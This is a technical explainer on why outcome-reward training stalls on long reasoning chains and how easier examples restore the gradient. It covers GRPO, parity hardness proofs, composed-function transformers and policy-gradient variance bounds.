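# Vanishing gradients in learning long reasoning chains, and why adding easier examples helps

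## The problem: many steps, one final answer, and almost no gradient

Many tasks for neural networks, including long calculations and most proofs, take a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The simplest way to train a network on such a task is to check only its final answer, because answers are easy to grade, while worked solutions take human effort to write and sometimes don't exist. But if every training problem is long, a model that starts out weak almost never gets a whole problem right, so checking the final answer gives almost no information about which steps were good, and learning stalls. Adding shorter problems of the same kind can restart learning, even when the goal is to solve only the long ones.

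### Following arrows

Here is a list of arrows between letters, in scrambled order: K→B, A→F, D→K, M→T, B→Q, F→M. The task is to start at D, follow the arrows until there are none left to follow, and name the last letter. D leads to K, K to B and B to Q, and no arrow leaves Q, so the answer is Q. This takes three steps, which must be done in order because you can't look up the arrow out of K until you know that K comes next. The number of dependent steps between question and answer is the chain length, or horizon. Starting from B makes an easy example with one step, and a list in which a hundred arrows follow one another makes a hard one. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example with two steps: John plays football, the football game is on Sunday, so on what day does John play?

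There are two common ways to train a model on the final answer alone. In supervised learning, the trainer gives the model the question and the right answer, Q, and adjusts the model to put more probability on Q. In the simplest version, the model has to answer immediately, doing all the steps inside its layers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt, which may include intermediate steps (a chain of thought), and a program checks the final answer. A rollout is one complete attempt. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, and is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

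In both cases nobody shows the model K and B, so in that sense it has to learn the steps from scratch, though it may already have been trained on much of the internet. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning starts.

### What a gradient is, and when there is none

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which training changes a little at a time. The gradient measures how much the training score would change if each parameter moved slightly. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that improves the score, by an amount proportional to the gradient, so when the gradient is zero the parameters don't change, even if the model performs badly.

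In supervised learning, the trainer can compute the gradient directly because the score is the probability the model gives to a known answer. Reinforcement learning has no text to imitate, so the trainer must estimate the gradient from samples. Policy gradient methods sample rollouts from the model (the "policy") and make the rewarded ones more likely. For each rollout, the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, takes the direction in parameter space that would make that rollout more probable and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results over all rollouts.

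Much current work on language models uses a relative of REINFORCE called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question many times, 64 in that paper, and each attempt is called a rollout. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout. If one of eight rollouts is right, the average reward is 0.125, so before the division the right one gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Training pushes the model towards the right rollout and, more weakly, away from each wrong one.

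Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call the uniform advantage a failure of credit assignment, because a rollout with nineteen good steps and one bad one gets the same advantage at every step as a rollout that was wrong from the start. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems where this keeps happening the "dead zone". A group in which every rollout succeeds also contributes nothing, for the same reason. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes one exception, the penalty GRPO usually includes for drifting from a reference model. That term still has a gradient when all the rewards are equal, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference and gives no information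 about the task.

Dead groups are common. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with ordinary GRPO found a right answer to only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. A weak model fails on more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance comes from the missing gradient.

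### Two different problems with similar symptoms

"Vanishing gradient" also has an older, different meaning in machine learning. To compute a gradient in a deep network, the training program works backwards from the output and multiplies in a factor for each layer. If most of these factors are below one, the product shrinks, and the layers near the input hardly change. Engineers have largely fixed this by adding connections that let the gradient skip layers. Those connections don't help here, because when the final answer carries almost no information about any single step, the gradient is already close to zero at the output.

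A model may also fail because no setting of its parameters would solve the task. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using a version of the arrow problem with two chains, like the list above. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always answer correctly in one step once the chains are long enough. A transformer with a single layer can if it is allowed to write down the letters along the way. So if a model has to answer at once, more data of any kind would not make it reliable on long enough chains.

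Wang and colleagues show the opposite situation, in which the network can represent the solution but training can't feasibly find it. Their task has k rounds of pointer-following, and each round uses one link given in the question and one fixed association that the network must have learned (in their example, that a quarterback plays football). They construct a transformer that solves the task exactly with log₂ k + 1 layers, or five layers for 16 rounds. This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo and colleagues, because the depth still grows with k, though slowly. Wang and colleagues also prove that learning the task from long examples alone is exponentially hard for a broad class of methods that serves as a model of gradient descent.

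Suppose the network has learned nineteen of twenty hidden associations but has the last one wrong. The chain then leads to an arbitrary item, so the final answer is about as good as a guess. The network scores about the same as if it had learned none of the associations, which is roughly why there is almost no gradient near the start of training.

### A toy model

A model with one parameter, θ, and no layers is enough to show how large the effect is. In this model, the policy gets each step right with probability s, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The value of s depends on θ through the sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At θ = 0, s is 0.5.

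The chance of getting all L steps right is s^L, and this is also the average outcome reward. Its derivative with respect to s is L s^(L−1). The derivative of the sigmoid is s(1 − s). Multiplying the two gives the gradient:

L s^L (1 − s)

At s = 0.5, this is 0.25 for L = 2 and about 0.0000095 for L = 20, roughly 26,000 times smaller.

REINFORCE gives the same figure and makes the problem easier to see. A successful rollout contains L correct steps, each of which pushes θ up by 1 − s, for a total push of L(1 − s). With s = 1/2 and L = 20, the total is 10, ten times the push from a successful two-step rollout. A success on a long problem is therefore very informative, but it happens only once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million. All the other attempts get zero reward and contribute nothing, so the average push is tiny.

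The same arithmetic applies to GRPO's groups. In a group of 8 rollouts on the two-step problem, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75^8, about 90%. On the twenty-step problem it is about 8 in a million, so the trainer would need about 131,000 groups, on average, to find one that produces any gradient. Groups of 64 would reduce this to about 16,000, but adding ten more steps to the problem would far more than cancel that gain. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight, but has no effect until one occurs.

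Mixture training combines easy and hard examples in fixed proportions. Suppose half of the training examples have two steps and half have twenty. At s = 0.5, the gradient of the mixture is half of 0.25 plus half of almost nothing, or about 0.125, and nearly all of it comes from the short examples. Training on the short examples raises s, and the table shows how this affects the long ones.

| s | Gradient, L = 2 | Gradient, L = 20 | Chance of any success in 8 rollouts, L = 20 |
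| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0000095 | 0.0008% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.0048 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.046 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 64% |

The gradient from the long examples (L = 20) overtakes the one from the short examples near s = 0.88, and at s = 0.9 it is about 0.24. The model therefore learns first from the easy examples and then, once it can, from the hard ones, even though the mixture is fixed. This is called an implicit curriculum. If training follows the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1, getting from s = 0.5 to s = 0.9 takes about 11,800 units of time on the long examples alone and about 14 on the mixture.

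The drawback of adding easier examples is a distribution shift, a difference between the examples the model trains on and those it will face. If the real task is twenty-step problems, half of the training set no longer matches it. Ran-Milo and colleagues measure how heavily a training set is weighted towards easy examples by its simplicity mass, the share of training examples that lie within a given number of steps of the answer. At distance two, the simplicity mass is one half in the toy mixture and zero in the set with only long examples.

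A stronger base model can learn from longer problems, but there is still a length beyond which training stalls. A policy that starts at s = 0.9 solves a 20-step problem 12% of the time and needs no help at that length, but it solves a 200-step problem less than once in a billion attempts.

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related model, in which the probability of success is again a product over steps. It finds that the ratio of signal to sampling noise in the estimated gradient grows in proportion to the number of rollouts times the success rate. Training a weak model directly on full-length chains therefore requires a number of rollouts per update that grows exponentially with chain length.

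### The assumption that carries the result

Adding short examples helps because short and long problems use the same step and therefore share a single parameter, s. Training on the short problems raises s for the long ones too. If the long problems had their own parameter, the short examples would not help with them. The gradient on that parameter would stay at 0.0000095, or half that, since the long problems now make up only half of the data.

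Real tasks fall somewhere in between, and a measurement by Motwani and colleagues suggests where. They strung grade-school word problems together so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and tested a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, before any further training. It solved 82.79% of single problems. If a chain only required repeating the same step, the model should have solved 68.54% of chains of two and 56.75% of chains of three, but it solved 35.06% and 20.07%. The longer problems require a skill that single problems don't, perhaps keeping track of intermediate results, and Motwani and colleagues add a separate factor for it at each depth. Each of their steps is a whole word problem, which is much bigger than following an arrow, so the gap may not be as wide elsewhere. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the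 same limit in training. Mixing in easier graph-search problems got a stalled model to learn the hard ones, but only when the easier problems called for the same kind of search.

The toy model also leaves out lucky guesses. In the list of six arrows, only Q and T have no arrow leaving them, so a model that guesses between the two earns a reward half the time, and most groups contain both successes and failures. The gradient can still vanish, because the reward then barely depends on the steps. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves for one such setting that, beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small even when rewards do arrive.

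A long chain could be slow to learn because the reward comes only after the last step, or because the target is small. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two. Its simulated agent picks a sequence of movements, learns by REINFORCE, and gets most of its reward only if it ends up close to a certain point. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions of the space and with the agent's initial distance from the target, relative to the target's size. Under the usual way of scaling the starting parameters, it did not grow with the number of time steps. But the agent's movements add up, so a later step to the right can correct an earlier step too far to the left. In the toy model no later step can correct a wrong arrow, so length slows learning by shrinking the target, from one attempt in four at L = 2 to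 one in a million at L = 20.

### Where the idea of starting easy came from

Animal trainers were starting with easier tasks long before anyone trained a neural network. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first experiment to 1927, when dogs learned to tell visual patterns apart with and without seeing easier ones first. The psychologist B. F. Skinner later wrote about the practice as "shaping". In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network could learn a simple grammar if it started small, but Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned this conclusion six years later.

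Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) introduced the name in *Curriculum Learning*. They defined a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions that starts with most of the weight on easy examples, becomes more varied at every stage, and ends with the target distribution. More loosely, a curriculum is any schedule that presents examples in order of difficulty, so a fixed mixture is not a curriculum. In one of their experiments, a network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of the maximum training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets together from the start did significantly worse, and one trained only on the easy shapes did poorly. They explained this by suggesting that the easy examples act as a smoothed version of the problem and lead training towards a better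 solution. The network without a curriculum also learned the task, but less well, so its training had not stalled.

That may be why curriculum learning has had mixed results since then. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tried thousands of orderings on standard benchmark datasets and found only marginal benefits, with random order doing as well as easy-to-hard or better. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. In their mathematical model of an agent that learns by REINFORCE, a curriculum adds little when the reward is informative everywhere, but the agent may need one to learn at all when only a small target gives an informative reward.

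## Proofs for supervised learning: parity and composed functions

The toy model has only one parameter. To prove that networks with many parameters, like those people train in practice, stall on long chains, theorists need a task they can analyse exactly, and they usually choose parity. The input is a string of d bits, each worth +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of those bits, and the network has to learn from examples which k they are. The product can be computed one bit at a time, so k is the chain length. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a single hidden layer of k + 1 neurons can represent any parity of k bits exactly, so if a network of that size doesn't learn parity, the problem is in the training.

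### Why single bits give no clue

Suppose the answer is the product of bits 2, 5 and 9, and each bit is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Among strings where bit 2 is +1, the answer is the product of bits 5 and 9, which is +1 half the time. Among strings where bit 2 is −1, the answer is also +1 half the time. So bit 2 is uncorrelated with the answer. The partial product of bits 2 and 5 is also uncorrelated with the answer, because bit 9 flips the sign half the time.

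The same is true of every wrong set of bits. If we multiply the product over one set by the product over another, any bit in both sets appears twice and drops out. If the sets differ at all, this leaves a product of unbiased bits, which averages zero, so the correlation is 0. If the sets are identical, the correlation is 1. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that a learner that improves gradually therefore can't measure how close it is to the right set. A set with nine of the ten right bits correlates with the answer no better than a set with none of them, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits out of 100.

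Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on gradients. Hold the network's parameters w at any value, pick the hidden parity at random, and look at how much the gradient varies with the choice. They proved that

variance of the gradient ≤ G(w)² / |H|

where |H| is the number of functions that might be the target and G(w)² is an upper bound on the mean squared size of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters. If any subset of the d bits might be the relevant one, |H| is 2^d. The gradient itself may be large. But it is nearly the same whichever parity is the right one, so following it can't lead to the right one.

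The proof for squared error starts from the gradient for one parameter, which is the average of (p − h)·g, where p is the network's output, h is the hidden parity and g is the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter. The hidden parity affects this gradient only through the average of h·g, which is the correlation between h and g. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras, the squared correlations of g with all 2^d parities add up to at most the mean square of g, so their average is at most 1/2^d of that mean square. Adding up over the parameters gives the bound. The argument holds for any g, so the limit also applies to deeper or wider networks.

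At d = 30 there are about a billion parities, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically about 33,000 times smaller than G. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons. It performed worse as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than chance within any reasonable training time.

A small variance doesn't by itself prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes this objection and notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. The formal impossibility result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite therefore assumes that each gradient has an error, which can be much smaller than a computer's rounding error.

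### One fixed parity

The variance bound applies to a parity picked at random from a large class, so a particular algorithm might still do well on a particular parity. In fact, some algorithm trivially succeeds on any given parity. For example, a program that always outputs the product of all d bits computes the full parity without any data. But ordinary networks fail on the full parity in practice, and a bound over a class can't explain why. A proof about one fixed parity is stronger in this respect because it rules out a lucky match between the algorithm and the target, but it has to specify the network and its initialization.

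Shoshani and Shamir gave such a proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and each gradient descent update includes a little random noise. The training score is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one. For any fixed parity of k bits, the score almost certainly stays within exp(−k/18) of zero unless the number of steps, or some other quantity such as the width, is exponentially large in k.

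The gradient for a hidden neuron depends on how well the parity correlates with whether that neuron is switched on. For random weights, the mean square of this correlation is below 6·exp(−k/4). A neuron with equal weights on exactly the right bits can have a much larger correlation, around 1/√k, which is easily enough to learn from. But a random start is almost never near such a point, so the noise outweighs the gradient and training amounts to a random walk. The constants in the theorem are loose. With starting weights of unit variance and enough neurons to represent the parity, its conditions only hold for parities of more than a thousand bits, while in experiments networks fail to learn parities of far fewer bits.

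*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that the starting weights matter a great deal for learning the full parity. If every weight in the hidden layer starts at +1 or −1, at random, then a neuron's input depends only on how many of its weights agree with the string. This count determines the product of all the bits, up to a sign that is the same for every string. With these starting weights, a two-layer network learns the full parity in a number of steps polynomial in d, and errors of order 1/d in the weights do not prevent this. The same network with normally distributed starting weights does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps. The method relies on every bit being relevant, so it would be of little use for finding ten relevant bits among 100.

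### Biased bits as easier examples

Now suppose the trainer chooses inputs in which each bit has mean m, so that it is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. A relevant bit times the answer leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits, which averages m^(k−1). The bit alone averages m and the answer averages m^k, so the covariance is

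m^(k−1) − m·m^k = m^(k−1)(1 − m²)

For an irrelevant bit, the product with the answer contains k + 1 independent bits and has mean m^(k+1), so the covariance is m^(k+1) − m·m^k = 0. With any bias, each relevant bit can be identified individually by its nonzero covariance with the answer.

| m | Average number of −1s among ten relevant bits | Covariance, k = 10 | Covariance, k = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
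| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0000014 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.0052 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

At m = 0.9, about 2,000 examples are enough to separate ten relevant bits from ninety irrelevant ones by covariance alone. The covariance is largest at m = √((k − 1)/(k + 1)), and if m is set to this value for each k, doubling k only about halves the covariance. If m stays at 0.5, going from k = 10 to k = 20 divides the covariance by about a thousand.

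These biased strings are easy examples in a sense close to the one used so far. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so only the −1s are real steps. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) suggest treating the number of −1s as the length of an example. At m = 0.9, the ten relevant bits usually contain at most one −1. When they contain one, that bit alone makes the answer negative. If m is too close to 1, almost every string is all +1s and there is little to learn from.

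Training on biased strings alone does not teach the whole task, however. With 100 bits and m = 0.9, a typical biased string has about five −1s, while a typical uniform string has about fifty, so learning the biased strings does not ensure correct answers on uniform ones. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train in two stages, first on biased strings to find the relevant positions and then on uniform strings to fit the answer. They prove that a two-layer network can learn parities of any even size k this way. This takes about d^19 operations with a standard loss (for k at most d/2) and about d³k^8 with a loss designed for the proof. Both are impractical for large d, but in each the exponent of d does not depend on k. Without the biased stage, gradient methods of limited precision need d^Ω(k) operations, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to k.

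Their experiments used more ordinary training. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned a 20-bit parity over 100 bits in 16,000 epochs, starting with m = 0.95. Its error on uniform strings stayed at one half throughout the biased stage, then dropped quickly to zero after the switch. Without the biased stage, the network learned nothing in 25,000 epochs. The formula also predicts which biases fail. For a ten-bit parity, training took more than 100,000 steps both when m was near 0 and when it was 0.998, where the covariance is only about 0.004.

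All of this works because the same bits are relevant in the easy and hard strings. Cornacchia and Mossel also built functions whose answer is the product over one set of bits when the string contains few +1s, and over a completely different set when it contains many. Training on strings with few +1s then teaches the network the wrong positions for strings with many. They prove that every curriculum with a bounded number of stages fails on some function of this type, whichever fully connected network of polynomial size is used. This is the proved counterpart of the toy model in which long problems have their own parameter.

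#### Ordering the examples, or only mixing them

Cornacchia and Mossel assume a trainer who can get labelled strings with any bias. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi instead study a fixed dataset, in which a small fraction ρ of the strings is biased and the rest are uniform. The trainer can choose only the order of the strings. A two-layer network that trains on the biased strings first can learn any parity of bounded size in about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the proof, the weights on relevant bits increase at a rate set by m^(k−1)(1 − m²), the covariance calculated above, while the other weights stay near zero.

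If the network trains on the unsorted dataset, the biased strings contribute to the gradient only in proportion to ρ. For parities of at least six bits and ρ = 1/d⁴, a network of about the same size then needs about d² steps. The proof assumes noisy gradients and large batches. The gap is much smaller than the exponential ones above, and it only appears when easy examples are extremely rare. At d = 100, ρ = 1/d⁴ means that one string in 100 million is biased. In experiments with a five-bit parity over 100 bits, the advantage of ordering shrank as the biased strings became more common. When they made up half of the data, training on them first took more steps than training on everything at once. An unordered mixture seems to be enough if it contains plenty of easy examples.

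### Composed functions

Parity is a poor model of reasoning in one way. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, and a single hidden layer can do all of it at once. The k-fold composition task of Wang and colleagues removes this objection, because each step needs the result of the one before. There are N items. The task has k hidden permutations π₁, …, π_k, which never change and which the network must learn. Each question supplies k new permutations σ₁, …, σ_k and a starting item x, and the answer is

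σ_k(π_k( … σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) … ))

Each π is a table of the memorised associations described earlier, and each σ is a list of links given in the question.

The transformer that solves this with log₂ k + 1 layers doubles the number of rounds it covers with each layer after the first. In an attention layer, each position in the input takes a weighted average of what the other positions hold, with weights set by the layer's attention parameters. The question takes up kN positions, one for each entry of each list. In the first layer, the position for item j in list i puts all its weight on the entry for π_i(j) and copies what is there, so it holds the result of one full round starting from j. In the second layer, it puts all its weight on the position where the next round starts from that result and copies the outcome, which gives two rounds. The third layer combines two of these two-round results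 to cover four rounds, and in the same way the fourth layer covers eight and the fifth covers sixteen.

### The lower bound for long examples alone

To show that training can't find this solution from k-fold questions alone, Wang and colleagues use the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner gets no individual examples. It chooses a function of the question and the answer, and receives that function's average over all the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent fits this model fairly well, since each component of the gradient is an average over the data, and an average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n.

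Any such learner provably needs N^Ω(k) queries, or a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)), to learn the task. As a rule of thumb, the tolerance τ corresponds to 1/√n for n examples, which would make either the running time or the number of examples exponential in k. In principle, however, about kN log N examples contain enough information to distinguish the (N!)^k possible sets of hidden permutations. For ten items and sixteen rounds, that is around 370 examples.

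As with parity, the difficulty is that the training signal shrinks exponentially, here with the number of wrong rounds. A candidate function with some wrong hidden permutations starts from the same item as the true function. In a round where the candidate is wrong, the two chains usually separate, and because the permutations in the question are random, they can only meet again by chance. If the wrong permutation matches the right one on F of the N items, that round multiplies the candidate's advantage over guessing by (F − 1)/(N − 1). Two random permutations match on one item on average, so this factor is usually small and often zero. With ten items and two matches per round, it is 1/9. One wrong round then leaves an advantage of about 10 percentage points, which is easy to detect, but sixteen leave about one part in two thousand trillion. A nearly trained network would therefore have a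 usable signal, but training starts with every round wrong.

### How shorter chains make it learnable

Wang and colleagues prove two positive results for the same transformer. In the curriculum version, the first stage trains on one-round questions, the second on two-round questions, the third on four-round questions, and so on up to k rounds. Each stage takes one large gradient step on the attention parameters and one on the readout, which turns the network's final state into an answer. With about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the trained network assigns probability close to 1 to the right answer for every question of every length used in training. For N = 5 and k = 64, k⁴N⁶ is about 260 billion, which makes the method wasteful, though N^k is far larger, at about 5 × 10^44.

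The first stage shows why short questions are much more informative. At the start, the network spreads its attention evenly. For a one-round question that begins with item j in list i, the right answer appears once in each of the k lists, and the gradient increases the attention to all those places. In the other lists the answer's place is random, so these increases cancel out over many examples. In list i the answer is always in place π_i(j), because the answer is defined as the item in that place. The remaining gradient therefore points towards the hidden permutation, and its size shrinks only polynomially in k and N.

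In the other positive theorem, training has no stages. The training set mixes questions with 1, 2, 4, …, k rounds from the beginning, and every step updates the attention parameters of all layers. The number of examples needed is of the same order as with staged training. The layers still learn in sequence because of how attention passes information upwards.

All attention parameters start at zero, so each layer weights all positions equally and outputs the same average at every position. Layer 2 is supposed to learn which of layer 1's results to copy. Moving its attention towards a position changes its output in proportion to the difference between that position's value and the average value. Since layer 1 has put the same value at every position, this difference is zero, and so the gradient for layer 2 is zero. The same argument applies to all higher layers.

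Layer 1 is the exception, because it reads the entries of the question directly, and these differ. It learns the hidden permutations from the one-round questions in the first gradient step, after which its outputs differ from position to position. Where layer 2 attends then affects the result, so the two-round questions produce a gradient, and layer 2 learns in the second step. Layer 3 can then learn in the same way, and so on upwards. In general, layer t + 1 gets no gradient until layer t has learned to produce something other than an average. This is exactly true only with unlimited data and perfect learning at each step. Finite data introduces small errors, but Wang and colleagues show for the staged version that these add up only in proportion to the number of layers, and they give a corresponding proof for the mixture. The result is an implicit curriculum that depends on the shortest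 questions, since the sequence can't start without them. Their small experiments agree with the theorems.

### How far the proofs reach

Statistical query bounds don't apply to algorithms that use exact individual examples instead of averages, such as Gaussian elimination. If +1 is written as 0 and −1 as 1, the parity becomes a sum of the relevant bits modulo 2. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknowns, and Gaussian elimination can solve the system from roughly d examples, all of them long and uniform. However, a few wrong labels make this method fail, and the usual conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can learn parity with noisy labels.

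Even gradient descent can escape the bound in principle. Shoshani and Shamir cite work in which a specially designed network, with carefully chosen starting weights, carries out Gaussian elimination while it trains on single examples. Nobody trains such networks in practice. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi add that there is no known way to prove lower bounds for gradient descent on individual examples without added noise, though they don't expect it to do better on ordinary networks. The evidence that ordinary training fails on long parities therefore comes from proofs when gradients are noisy or averaged, and from experiments in other cases.

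The positive proofs also assume easier training conditions than those used in practice. Cornacchia and Mossel train one layer at a time, from starting values that suit the analysis. Wang and colleagues fix the part of each layer that determines what it copies and where it puts the copy. The fixed parts contain no information about the hidden permutations, but they do build in the doubling scheme, and the paper shows that with zero starting values they would get no gradient from this data on average. Wang and colleagues also assume that k is a power of two and use a simplified, attention-only transformer. The theorems show that a mixture can provide the missing signal, but not that a standard transformer will learn the doubling scheme by itself.

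An experiment in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the lower bounds may overstate the difficulty of some tasks. A transformer was trained to memorise a large graph in which many long paths branch out from one central point. It then had to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint, which requires picking the right branch at the first step. If the network stored the graph as a table of separate links, it would have to compose as many lookups as the path has steps, and learning that should take exponential time. The transformer learned the task anyway, even on massive graphs and for endpoints whose full paths it had not trained on. It had come to represent points on the same path close together, which turned a long chain into something like a single step. The training data did include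 every individual link as a one-step example, but nothing between one step and the full path. The graph also stayed the same throughout, whereas half of the links in the k-fold task are new in every question, so a network can't learn a representation of them in advance.

#### Tasks with nothing hidden

The rule in the arrow problem is always the same, so a bound based on the number of possible targets is uninformative. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for this situation, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that give a non-negligible amount of information about the answer to someone who already knows how often each token appears. For a parity of k bits, where k is at most half the total number of bits, the globality degree is k.

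Their main example is close to the arrow problem. A graph has either two separate loops of n points or one loop of 2n points, and the model must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps once n reached 7, and the number of steps needed by models with 25 and 85 million parameters also rose steeply. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved only the negative half, and only for a variant in which the graph has either three loops or one.

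The same work suggests that easier data may not help if a model can solve it with shortcuts. On random graphs with 24 links, where connected points were one to four steps apart, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests suggested that it had learned shortcuts, such as using how many links a point has, instead of following the links. Those shortcuts don't help on the loops.

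### Supervising the steps instead

Another solution is to show the network the intermediate results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) does this for a parity over half of the d bits. The training data contain the product of each pair of relevant bits, then the products of those products, and so on up to the answer. Each step depends on only two earlier values, and a simple recurrent network provably learns the whole sequence in polynomial time. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. Without the steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. In their experiment, a transformer the size of BERT-base (a well-known language model from 2018) learned nothing about the 32-bit version in over two million updates, but learned it easily with the steps. Wang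 and colleagues report that Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. In the terms of Abbe and colleagues, writing out the running product lowers the globality degree of parity from k to 2. However, someone has to supply the steps, and for parity this requires already knowing which bits are relevant.

Abbe and colleagues extended their theorem on the three-loop task to a transformer that writes intermediate text before it answers. Its training score depends only on the final answer, averaged over everything the model might write. The transformer still fails to beat chance by any useful margin. The theorem assumes that every training example has loops of the same size, so it doesn't cover a training set that also contains small loops.

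## Proofs for reinforcement learning: when an outcome reward can teach a step-by-step procedure

Abbe and colleagues' theorem on intermediate text covers only one task, with training examples of a single size. Proofs about policy gradients go further by giving a general condition under which the gradient vanishes. For one task, they also show that easy examples determine whether a model learns in polynomial time or stays almost unchanged for an exponential time.

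### When the reward hardly varies

GRPO gets nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward, and other policy gradient methods have a similar weakness. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a bound. Take one question, let V be the average reward over the model's own outputs, with every reward between −1 and 1, and let SD be the standard deviation of the reward over those outputs. Then

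size of the gradient of V ≤ 6 · L · γ · SD^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw scores for the next token. V itself does not appear on the right, so the bound is the same whether the average reward is good or bad.

The proof depends on the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Raising one token's probability lowers the others, so the gradient on a token's score is its probability times how much choosing that token changes the average reward. For any threshold c, if all rewards were within c of V, no such change could exceed 2c, and the gradient would be at most 2Lγc. By Chebyshev's inequality, outputs with rewards further from V have a total probability of at most SD²/c², and they can add at most 4Lγ · SD²/c² to the gradient. Choosing c = SD^(2/3) makes the two terms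 2Lγ · SD^(2/3) and 4Lγ · SD^(2/3), which sum to give the 6 in the bound.

The bound is loose. In the toy model with twenty steps and s = 0.5, SD is about 0.001 and γ is 1, so the bound is about 1.2. The true gradient is 0.0000095, and it would not exceed 0.36 for any value of s. At a hundred steps the bound falls to about 0.00000006. It therefore proves that the gradient vanishes as successes become rarer, but it greatly understates how fast.

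Rescaling the update does not help much, because the theorem applies to each question separately. Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges small gradients, but it rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch, so a question with a vanishing gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO, an older relative of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model.

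Better sampling does not solve the problem, because it remains even with exact gradients. For a linear classifier trained this way, Razin and colleagues prove that the time reinforcement learning takes to prefer the right label grows at least as fast as 1/SD², while supervised training on that label takes time that grows no faster than ln(1/SD). Ignoring constants, SD = 0.001 gives a million for reinforcement learning and about seven for supervised training. The gap arises because supervised training follows the gradient of ln p, where p is the probability of the right label, while reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, which equals p times the gradient of ln p. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens a right answer only in proportion to how likely the model already is to give it.

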